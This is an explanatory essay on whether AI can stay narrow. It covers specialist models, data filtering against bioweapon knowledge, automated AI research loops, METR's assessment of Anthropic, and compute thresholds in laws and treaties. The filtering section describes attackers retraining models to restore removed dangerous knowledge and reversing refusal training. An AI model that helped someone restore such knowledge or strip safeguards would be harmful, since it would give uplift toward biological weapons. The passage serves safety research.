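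Programming offers a more direct comparison because OpenAI built both systems. Its engineers further trained the o1 reasoning model for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics and called the result o1-ioi. They also wrote a strategy under which it generated 10,000 candidate programs for each part of a problem, grouped those that behaved alike, ranked them with tests it had written, and chose which to submit.

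| System | Submissions allowed per problem | Score |
|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | 50 | 213 |
| o1-ioi | 10,000 | 362 |
| o3 | 50 | 396 |

Under the normal limit of 50 submissions, o1-ioi ranked at the 49th percentile of contestants. It reached the gold-medal standard only when OpenAI relaxed that limit. The later o3 model reached the standard on the same problems with 50 submissions and without the hand-written strategy. On difficult problems, o3 sometimes wrote a simple, slow program to check the answers of its faster one, a technique it learned through reinforcement learning.

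This is good evidence that hand-written strategies go out of date quickly. It's weaker evidence against specialization itself, because o3 was a newer model trained with much more reinforcement learning, a lot of it on programming. A fair test would compare o3 with a version of o3 specialized for the contest. The specialized version might well have won, but a company has little reason to build it if it can get most of the benefit by waiting for its next general model.

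### Specialists remain ahead in proteins and weather

General models have not replaced specialized ones in predicting protein structures. AlphaFold 2 has only about 93 million parameters, but its design builds in facts about geometry, and it learned from a public archive of structures that laboratories had taken decades to collect. Progress still comes from specialized systems. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of DeepMind, announced a drug-design system that the company says more than doubled the accuracy of AlphaFold 3 on a hard test of predicting how small molecules bind to proteins.

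Weather forecasting also has powerful narrow systems. DeepMind's GraphCast, published in 2023, learned from about four decades of reconstructed weather and produces a ten-day global forecast in under a minute. It beat the leading conventional forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures. GenCast, which DeepMind released a year later, estimates the probabilities of different outcomes and beat the best conventional system of that kind on 97% of measures. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts put its own machine-learning model into regular operation in 2025.

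A language model is badly suited to weather forecasting. GraphCast describes the atmosphere with 227 numbers at each of about a million points, or roughly 236 million numbers for every six hours of forecast. A language model that wrote one number per token, at 100 tokens a second, would need 27 days to write out one six-hour step. GraphCast also has only 37 million parameters, about 1/65,000 as many as Qwen4-Max, so it would be far cheaper to run even if a language model could match its accuracy.

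Specialized systems seem to keep their lead over general ones when the inputs and outputs are measurements instead of language, when a large archive of past cases exists, and when success is easy to define. Olympiad problems and computer programs are forms of text, so a general model's pretraining covers much of what it needs for them. This explanation fits the cases here, but there are only a few, and researchers have spent far less money trying to build a general model for weather than they have on language.

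General systems may still be needed in fields where specialized systems lead. AlphaFold predicts protein structures, but people developing a drug still have to choose a disease, read the literature, design experiments and interpret surprising results. A general agent could do some of this work, using AlphaFold as a tool, or write and train a new specialized model when none exists. Drexler expected AI services to develop other AI services, and a general model may be the most practical way to do that development.

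### Whether mathematical training spreads

Developers who want an AI that is strong only in mathematics could take a pretrained model and train it further on mathematics alone. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan et al., 2025) compared more than 20 open reasoning models on mathematics, science, programming, planning and ordinary instruction following. Most of the models that had improved at mathematics did not improve much elsewhere.

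The models differed in many ways, so Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained two copies of Qwen3-14B on the same mathematics problems, one by imitating worked solutions and the other by reinforcement learning. Both improved at mathematics. The copy trained by reinforcement learning also improved in other subjects, while the copy trained by imitation often lost general abilities.

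Looking for an explanation, Huan and colleagues found that imitation had changed the models' internal representations and word choice much more than reinforcement learning had. This makes sense because imitation pushes a model toward someone else's way of writing, even where its own would have worked. Reinforcement learning reinforces solutions the model can already produce, so it can leave more of the model unchanged.

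The experiment is evidence against the idea that choosing narrow training problems will produce a narrow mathematician. Imitation makes the model narrower, but partly by damaging it, and further training could probably restore the lost abilities. Reinforcement learning, which developers of frontier models now use heavily, seems to carry some of the benefit into other fields. Both copies began as general models, so the study doesn't show what would happen to a system trained only on mathematics. It also used a model far smaller than today's frontier systems, where the amount of transfer could be quite different.

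### Removing one ability from a general model

The opposite approach is to build a general model that lacks specific knowledge. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, after removing documents that could help someone make biological weapons. They flagged documents using a list of suspicious terms, then used a small language model to select which ones to remove. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

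The filtered models did little better than chance on questions about dangerous biology and about as well as unfiltered models on unrelated tests. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The models were more than ten times as resistant to this training as models protected by earlier methods. Filtering is harder to undo because an attacker has to supply the missing knowledge. The earlier methods train a complete model to refuse requests or suppress knowledge it already has, so an attacker only has to reverse a small amount of training.

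However, a filtered model could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt. The filter had removed facts but left the ability to read and reason about them, so a model connected to a search engine could look up much of what it lacked. The experiment also used small models, and a frontier model might work out some of the missing facts from the ordinary biology left in its training data. O'Brien and colleagues tested knowledge more than the practical ability to use it.

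The filter's precision matters too. In 2025 Anthropic tested filtering out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The filtering reduced a model's accuracy on harmful questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would score 25%. It removed only a third of the model's advantage over guessing, though it didn't significantly harm the model's other abilities.

In January 2026 Neil Rathi and Alec Radford reported that filtering individual tokens worked better than filtering whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. With filtering, their largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, would need about 7,000 times as much computation to reach a given level in medicine. The filter also worked better on larger models than on smaller ones, which is encouraging, though even the largest was tiny by 2026 standards.

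### What makes a capability separable

The filtering results suggest that knowledge can be separated from a model's other abilities when a limited and recognizable set of documents teaches it. A filter can find instructions for growing a particular pathogen because few texts contain them. But a model can learn something about planning from a recipe, a military history or a novel about a bank robbery, and no filter could remove all such texts and leave a useful model. The same is true of reading comprehension, general reasoning and understanding what other people want.

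Mathematics and programming fall in between. A developer could filter out most computer code or formal proofs, and later training can raise a model's mathematical skill without adding much knowledge. But the experiments on Qwen3-14B suggest that practice in mathematics can improve reasoning elsewhere, so it is easier to add the skill separately than to confine its effects to mathematics. A company might also not want to remove code from its training data, because agents write programs for many jobs unrelated to software.

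Narrow systems are easiest to build for skills that have their own kind of data, because engineers can leave language out entirely. GraphCast, a weather forecasting model, can't write an email because it wasn't trained on text. The same method won't produce a narrow lawyer or research assistant, whose work requires understanding text about almost anything. Developers can restrict that kind of system through its permissions and the software around it, for example by allowing it to handle only contracts or by cutting off its internet access. But the model would still have its broader abilities, and someone who obtained its parameters could use them.

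## Automating AI research as a narrow path to general AI

A system that was good at AI research and nothing else would count as narrow, but it might be able to build a general one. This weakens the argument, often made by skeptics, that AGI is not near because today's models lack lasting memory and good judgment. Even if the models have these faults, they might be able to do enough research to produce successors without them.

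In 2021, Holden Karnofsky described a process for automating science and technology that he thought could transform the world without being AGI. Automating AI research is a much narrower task than automating all of science. It requires no patients or wet laboratories, and many of the experiments produce a score within hours. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) argues that even an AI with broader abilities would improve itself faster by building a specialist AI to do the research. This specialist would probably start out as a general language model, since AI researchers read papers and write programs, but it could remain poor at most other work.

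### The feedback loop

AI that helps with AI research can speed up its own improvement:

1. AI agents suggest changes to the training method and write the code to test them.
2. The company runs the experiments on its chips and keeps the changes that help.
3. The improved method reaches the same level of ability with less computation.
4. The company can now run more agents on the same chips, or train more capable ones, and it puts them to work on research.

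*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) measures the third step by "algorithmic efficiency", which doubles when a model of a given ability takes half as much computation to train. By one simple measure, it rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, doubling about every nine months. People did most of the work behind this increase, and it took more and more researchers and chips.

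Whether the loop speeds up depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Let A be software efficiency and Q the total research effort so far. The return to research, r, is the number of times A doubles when Q doubles once. In suitable units,

A = Q^r

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Each doubling of A then doubles the number of AI researchers that the chips can run. It takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the doubling before, but the workforce is twice as large, so it takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next ones take:

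| r | Second doubling | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 months | 48 | 96 |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 |
| 1.5 | 9.5 months | 7.6 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 8.5 months | 6.0 | 4.2 |

Progress slows down despite the growing workforce when r is below 1, and keeps accelerating when r is above 1. At r = 2, the formula gives infinite efficiency after 41 months, which is impossible, so something the formula leaves out would have to stop the process before then.

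If efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, r is the ratio of their growth rates. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both have roughly tripled each year, which puts r at about 1, the threshold for acceleration. But the estimates of efficiency growth that they cite range from 1.5-fold a year, for pretraining at small scale, to tenfold, for the whole training process. If effort tripled each year, r could be anywhere from 0.4 to 2.1, so the data don't show whether fully automated research would speed up or slow down.

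### When experiments run short

The AI researchers in this example need chips only for thinking, but real researchers also need them to run experiments. Ege Erdil and others argue that companies multiplied their researchers and chips at the same time, so past progress can't show what extra thinking alone would have achieved.

A fixed supply of experiments can stop the acceleration even when r is high. Let L be the amount of research labor and E the computing power for experiments, both starting at 1. If each substitutes poorly for the other (the elasticity of 0.5 used earlier for the wider economy), research effort per year is R, where

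1/R = ½ (1/L + 1/E)

With ten times the labor and the same chips, R rises only to 1.8, and even unlimited labor raises it only to 2. Once R stops rising, each doubling of efficiency takes 1.4 times as long as the one before, even with r = 2.

Experiments already use a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing in 2024 on final training runs, and most of the rest on experiments. One study tried to measure how well labor can replace experiments, but its results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company could give its teams random amounts of labor and computing power and compare their progress. A cheaper method would be to ask managers how much faster they would move with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both.

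A common reply is that better algorithms also reduce the computation that experiments need. If a model of a given ability takes half as much computation to train, the same chips can train twice as many. The reply holds for ideas that researchers can test on small models. But if testing an idea takes a tenth of a company's chips for a year, the company can run only ten such tests a year, however good its algorithms get. The compute objection is therefore strongest if the most important ideas can be shown to work only at large scale.

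AI may also speed up only part of the work. Suppose training has two necessary processes that each use half of the computation, and AI improves only one. Even if that process no longer needs any computation, total efficiency only doubles. Some parts are close to a natural limit. For example, a program that already runs at half of a chip's theoretical speed can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI progress to come in "growth spurts" that stall when the remaining work becomes the bottleneck.

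The number of chips won't stay fixed, because better models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips and data. This second loop can keep progress going when the research loop is too weak on its own, but it depends on chip factories and power stations and is much slower.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself yet

People still direct the research, so an r above 1 isn't enough today. The loop sustains itself only if

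r × (growth in research productivity per point of ability) × (points of ability gained from better algorithms) > 1

Cunningham and colleagues measure ability in points on Epoch AI's index. They put r at 1 and the last term at 6.5, which means that a doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points would have to make research about twice as productive, or roughly 15% more productive per point. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that the actual figure since coding agents appeared has been about 9%. The strength of the loop is then

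1 × 0.09 × 6.5 = 0.585

which is a little over half of what it needs to be. They conclude that the loop isn't self-sustaining yet, but that it is getting stronger and might become so in the near future.

Also in September 2026, Ramez Naam made the more skeptical claim that the loop is several times too weak. The difference could easily come from the 9% figure, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. If the true figure were 3%, the loop would be five times too weak.

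A loop that can't sustain itself can still speed up progress a great deal while companies keep adding people and chips. If the loop's strength, x, stays constant and is below 1, the pace of progress eventually rises by a factor of 1/(1 − x). A strength of 0.585 would make progress 2.4 times as fast, and this speedup would fade only if the other inputs stopped growing. A company's progress can therefore double in speed while the loop is still far from a runaway explosion.

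### METR's study of Anthropic

The best evidence from inside a company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR accepted no payment from Anthropic but did accept free use of its models. thezvi lists the data METR's staff could examine, including test scores for unreleased models, training computation, spending on AI agents, internal surveys, and records of which staff had contributed to which advances. They also held about 15 interviews.

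METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index. Scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

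METR's figure for the acceleration is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic gave when it released Haiku 5.5, because it includes newer models that only Anthropic can use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of these models between July and October.

The estimate is sensitive to the method. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR suggests that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

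METR is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR guesses AI accounts for about 80% of it, an estimate METR calls very uncertain. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made it about 1.7 times as fast. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. One possible cause is the switch to reasoning models, which Epoch AI found to be improving faster than other models. Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, so METR's baseline period includes both the older, slower kind of progress and the newer kind.

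Anthropic's employees report much larger effects. In informal polls in October, those using its best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the figure they gave for an earlier model a few months before. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. If they are accurate, most of the employees' productivity gain isn't speeding up the company's progress, which is what the compute argument would predict. It's at least as likely that the employees overestimated the gain.

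Another estimate is based on Anthropic's statement that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that this implies each researcher got more than twice as much done, if a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. For example, if coding has a weight of one third in a standard production formula and the rest of the work stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^(1/3), or 2. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. However, in the study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, coding activity rose far more than releases did. If the same relationship held at Anthropic, eight times the code would mean about 1.7 times the output.

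METR's result is also a rough test of the claims about the loop's strength. If AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast and the effect has fully built up, the formula above gives a strength of about 0.4. If the effect is still building up, the loop is stronger than that. METR's result fits the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues fairly well, but it fits Naam's claim less well, because a loop three times too weak could make progress at most 1.5 times as fast. However, the low end of METR's range, a total acceleration of 1.3, would be consistent with his claim.

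### The evidence Anthropic withheld

METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any information that wasn't already public, and according to METR, it removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published its main conclusions and a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on the day the report came out, in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen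 the risks METR was studying. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, complains that readers got a verdict without the evidence they needed to judge it. He points to an earlier gap between what Anthropic said in public and in private. In August, the company's public report described the speedup from AI as large but less than twofold. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the overall figure could plausibly be above 2. METR judged that the public report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

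METR had criticized Anthropic's reporting before METR got this much access. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's models as of July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold.

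The critics are right about the most important questions. Infobae notes that METR itself admits the public has to rely on METR's judgment more than would be ideal. Outsiders can't check the 80% estimate. They also can't check whether bottlenecks lie ahead, because Anthropic removed that analysis, according to thezvi, who wants Congress to subpoena the full report. The acceleration itself is easier to verify, because once Anthropic releases the models, anyone can test whether their scores fit the trend.

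It is also unclear which way Anthropic would want to mislead people. It had a reason to appear to be making fast progress because it was about to sell shares to the public, but its chief executive was calling for the industry to slow down. METR saw the withheld evidence and has shown that it will contradict the company, so its conclusions are worth taking seriously, but they remain the judgment of one small group whose members disagreed.

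### Research taste

Researchers often use "taste" to mean the ability to choose good questions and guess which experiments will work. If AI lacks taste, human judgment will limit the pace of research however fast AI writes code. The two NeurIPS projects in which agents did all the engineering but got poor results suggest that AI does lack it. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI was speeding up their work mainly as an assistant rather than by making discoveries on its own, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

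Cunningham and colleagues cite mixed research. In one study, reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with people's, while another found that AI was weak at taste and execution. Company tests show that models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to optimize a program, but fail at most complex debugging problems. Better measurements may not come soon, since Kinniment and colleagues report that abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

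A lack of taste would limit how much AI could speed up research, but the limit could be high. If people still had to do 10% of the work at their usual speed and AI did the rest instantly, research would go ten times as fast. AI could also make up for poor taste by using more computing power to try more ideas. If one in five of a good researcher's ideas works and only one in 20 of an AI's does, the AI needs four times as many experiments for each success. That is practical when experiments are small, but not when each one uses a large part of the company's chips.

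METR saw no evidence that a shortage of algorithms, data, or computing power for training or experiments would seriously hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. But its view of these limits changed several times as it learned more, and it isn't confident in its current one. The finding is still evidence against the view that bottlenecks have already made the loop harmless. It's weaker evidence about what would happen if Anthropic's supply of chips stopped growing, because the supply never stopped growing during the study.

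### Whether skill at AI research carries over

Faster AI research leads to AGI only if its discoveries also help in fields where good work is hard to recognize. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which raise economic output. Only narrow capabilities speed up further AI research, so algorithms could improve at an accelerating rate while the rest of the economy saw little benefit. They think it more realistic that the gains would extend to most work that is easy to check, including much of mathematics and programming, and might later spread to other work.

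METR has the same doubt about its own result. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that the acceleration may apply only to tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and not to "messy" ones. If so, Anthropic could be improving its models' programming twice as fast without improving their management skills any faster.

The argument that progress in AI research would carry over to other fields is that models may mainly lack better ways of learning, which AI research looks for. A method that let a model remember what it learned at work, or learn a procedure from five examples, would be as useful in a law firm as in a software company. Researchers can also test such a method quickly, for example by teaching a model invented office rules, giving it a few million words of other work, and checking whether it still follows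 the rules. A system with no knowledge of law could therefore invent the learning method that makes a good AI lawyer possible.

Other fields lack the necessary data. No algorithm can determine whether a drug prevents strokes over ten years before anyone has taken it for ten years. Business strategy does have data in company records, but these show only the results of the decisions people made, not those of the alternatives. If an AI researcher trained a model on records up to 2015 and scored its advice against what happened next, it might produce a model that predicts managers' decisions well but gives them bad advice.

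People face the same shortage of data, but some become good doctors and managers after a few thousand cases. A machine that learned as efficiently could study the records of a thousand hospitals and pass what it learned to every copy of itself. How much automated AI research helps in other fields therefore depends on whether it can find a learning method with roughly human sample efficiency. Sample efficiency also accounts for much of the gap between the AI Futures Project's superhuman AI researcher and an AI that could automate all white-collar work. If automated research finds only better ways to train on tasks that can be scored quickly, it could produce AIs that are extraordinary at programming and mathematics but still need people to decide what is worth doing.

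## Laws, contracts and treaties that separate narrow from general AI

An AI that could do only AI research would be narrow, but a government that feared general AI would be unlikely to want to exempt it. A law, contract or treaty that separates narrow from general AI needs a test for such cases that a regulator, judge or inspector can apply. Most drafters rely on the amount of computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications that a chip performs.

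### The EU's general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act imposes special duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models", who must document their models, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. The Act defines these as models that display "significant generality" and are "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". *General-purpose AI models*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, contrasts them with a model that only spots faulty components on a production line.

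The Act doesn't specify how much generality is "significant". Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The compute threshold comes from the Act's preamble, which treats a model with a billion parameters and a lot of training data as general. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so 10^23 FLOP would train a billion-parameter model on about 17 trillion tokens, slightly more than Meta used for Llama 3.

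The Commission admits that compute is "an imperfect proxy" and lists models that the test misclassifies. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech passes the test because it outputs text. In such cases the guidelines fall back on whether the model is actually general, so a small but unusually versatile model can also qualify. Technology's Legal Edge complains in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) that "significant generality" is still undefined, so companies with borderline models have to judge for themselves.

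The Commission had first proposed a threshold of 10^22 FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). It raised the threshold because academics and nonprofits had built its examples of smaller models only for research. That is a sensible reason to spare those developers the paperwork, but it is unrelated to how general their models were.

A second threshold, 10^25 FLOP, identifies general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model above it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The model's developer must also assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the law as of July 2026, still uses this number. The Commission must change it when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

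Because the standard is relative, a model can fall behind it without becoming any safer. The developer of a model that was among the best in 2024 could now argue that the model no longer has high-impact capabilities, even if someone could do as much harm with it as before.

### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the companies' AGI clause from 2019 onward. Under the clause, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI existed, so the companies needed a more definite definition of AGI than the phrase about economically valuable work in OpenAI's charter. According to documents reported by The Information in December 2024, their 2023 agreement said OpenAI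 would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

An accountant could apply this test, but it doesn't measure generality. A narrow system could pass if it were extremely good at placing advertisements, and a fully general one could fail if competitors with equally good systems drove prices down to cost. Fletcher and Khan argue that a contractual threshold also changes both companies' incentives and may reward delay or vagueness about what a system can do.

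In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel confirmed AGI or 2030 ended, whichever came first. Experts can consider evidence that a profit figure leaves out. But GPT-6 Astra does well under some definitions of AGI and badly under others, so a panel's verdict on it might have depended mostly on who its members were.

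In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said that the AGI clause's definition and process were unchanged, but on April 27 they announced new terms. Microsoft now has a non-exclusive license through 2032. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a cap, and Microsoft (2026) says they are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes this phrase to mean that the AGI clause is gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reports its removal. Quartz (2026) explains that Microsoft no longer has to assess whether AGI exists before working out its obligations.

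OpenAI and Microsoft replaced the disputed concept of AGI in their contract with dates and a sum of money, so the payments to Microsoft did not depend on whether AGI had arrived. A little over four months later, OpenAI's president suggested that the AGI era had begun.

### Proposals to allow only narrow AI

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wants governments to prevent anyone from building general systems. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that the main danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaFold is highly intelligent in its field but neither general nor autonomous, and a self-driving car is autonomous but not general. His proposal would impose stricter rules on systems that combine more of the three properties and cap training at 10^27 FLOP.

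There is no agreed measure of any of the three properties, so the cap is the only precise part. Autonomy is especially hard to assess because much of it comes from the software around the model. A developer could sell a general, intelligent model that only answers questions, and a customer could turn it into an agent in an afternoon.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which tens of thousands of people signed in late 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. It describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, but gives no test for this. An AI that was superhuman only at AI research wouldn't meet that description, though it might build something that did. This gap would be a much more serious fault in a law than it is in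 a petition.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that superintelligence would probably cause human extinction, have drafted a full treaty. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a worldwide moratorium based on a limit on compute. The MIRI draft, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, defines superintelligence as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody can safely test for that, so the draft also sets limits on training:

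- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train a model without permission.
- From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors must approve the training, with access to the code and data. Developers may use only techniques on an approved list.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is prohibited. For further training of models that already exist, the limit is 10^23.

Governments would also have to put any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so unmonitored groups this small would be of little use for a prohibited training run.

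The draft allows some narrow AI. An international technical body could exempt self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities it considers safe, even above 10^24 FLOP. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modeling, is "permitted and encouraged" if it doesn't advance general cognitive abilities.

### A narrow model that may be dangerous

Evo 2, which the Arc Institute released in 2025, is a model of DNA that can't write a sentence of English. It has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about nine trillion letters of genetic code, which implies roughly 2 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. Researchers have used models from the same family to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of about 300 designs worked in the laboratory. Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants from its training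 data, but a similar model trained on them might help someone design a dangerous pathogen.

Evo 2 was trained with about 20 times the EU's compute threshold for general-purpose models, but it outputs DNA, not language or images, so it doesn't qualify as one under the Commission's test. That result is correct, because Evo 2 isn't general. But only a general-purpose model can have "systemic risk" under the Act, so the Commission couldn't put a narrow biological model in that category however dangerous it was. The Act's separate rules for "high-risk" systems depend mainly on the intended use, such as hiring or policing, and designing pathogens isn't among the listed uses.

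The MIRI draft would do better at first, because its limit on training operations applies whatever the data, and training Evo 2 from scratch would exceed it. But the developers could ask for a medical exemption, since the model might also be excellent for drug discovery. The limits on further training wouldn't help much either. One pass over 10,000 viral genomes of 10,000 letters each would take Evo 2 about 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly 1/400 of the level at which monitoring starts.

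Supporters can fairly reply that a treaty against superintelligence isn't meant to deal with every dangerous technology. Governments could, for example, require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders, whether the customer had used a narrow model, a general one or neither. This is a good answer as long as nobody assumes that narrow models are safe enough to exempt from regulation.

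### A general model sold as a narrow product

The reverse problem arises when a company trains a general model but sells it only as a program for checking contracts. EU law handles this fairly well because its duties apply to the model as well as the product. The legal definition of a general-purpose model applies however the model reaches the market, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that building the model into an application doesn't exempt it.

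A developer might train a model to refuse anything except contract work so that it isn't classed as general. The Commission doesn't let developers avoid the systemic-risk category by citing safeguards. The same reasoning should apply to generality, since a model that refuses to discuss chemistry may still be able to.

A startup that adapts someone else's model usually avoids these duties, because they apply to it only if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute. For a model at the 10^25 FLOP threshold, the startup could use about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for further training, three times what the MIRI draft would allow for an entire new model. The original developer would still have its duties, but the startup could change the model considerably without becoming responsible for it as a general-purpose model.

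Exemptions by application are harder to police. Suppose a company asks the treaty's technical body for permission to train a medical assistant above 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors would see the training data and might notice that most of it was unrelated to medicine. But an assistant that talks to patients and reads research papers needs a broad command of language, so the company would have a good reason to include that data. The body would have to either approve a general model or refuse what may be the best kind of medical assistant.

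### Whether a rough line is good enough

People who favor these limits treat compute as a rough measure of danger. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. Compute is easy to define, and large training runs need thousands of expensive chips. Arms control has used rough numbers before. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, though a smaller bomb can also destroy a city.

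A rough line would also leave much useful narrow AI unaffected. The GraphCast figure below is an upper limit based on the 32 chips that DeepMind ran for about four weeks.

| Model or limit | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| MIRI draft: monitoring starts | 10^22 |
| GraphCast (weather) | at most 2 × 10^22 |
| EU: general-purpose model, if it generates language, images or video | 10^23 |
| MIRI draft: prohibition | 10^24 |
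| Evo 2 (DNA) | 2 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (language) | 3 × 10^24 |
| gpt-oss-120B (language) | 5 × 10^24 |
| EU: systemic risk | 10^25 |
| Aguirre: cap | 10^27 |

GraphCast is well below the prohibited level of training compute and the language models are above it, so the threshold separates them correctly. The DNA model Evo 2 is within a factor of two of DeepSeek-V3, which is too close for any compute threshold to separate such models reliably. Adding autonomy as a criterion, as Aguirre proposes, would help separate a DNA model from a general agent, but regulators would then have to monitor how customers use models as well as how developers train them.

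How much misclassification is tolerable depends on the harm it could cause. If the EU wrongly classifies a transcription model as general, the developer can object, and the worst result is probably unnecessary paperwork. If MIRI is right about the danger, a treaty that wrongly allowed one training run could lead to an irreversible disaster.

Critics mainly object that better algorithms erode any such limit, and Scher and colleagues accept this. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a model as capable as one that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take less than 10^22 after about 4.2 years (log 100 / log 3). Anyone could then train it without being monitored. The treaty's technical body could lower the limits, but it would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

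A limit on training also does not cover gains from using more computation when a model answers, or from a better harness, like the one that raised Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. The MIRI draft leaves prompting out of its definition of frontier methods, though its commentary says governments would also have to restrict research on how models run.

Scher and colleagues want to restrict research that makes general models more capable or cheaper to train, which would make a compute limit last much longer. But officials would have to separate narrow research from general research before anyone knew where it would lead. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, shows how hard that would be. Google researchers introduced it in 2017 and tested it mostly on machine translation, which looked like a specific application. By an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the design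 cut the compute needed for language models by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress.
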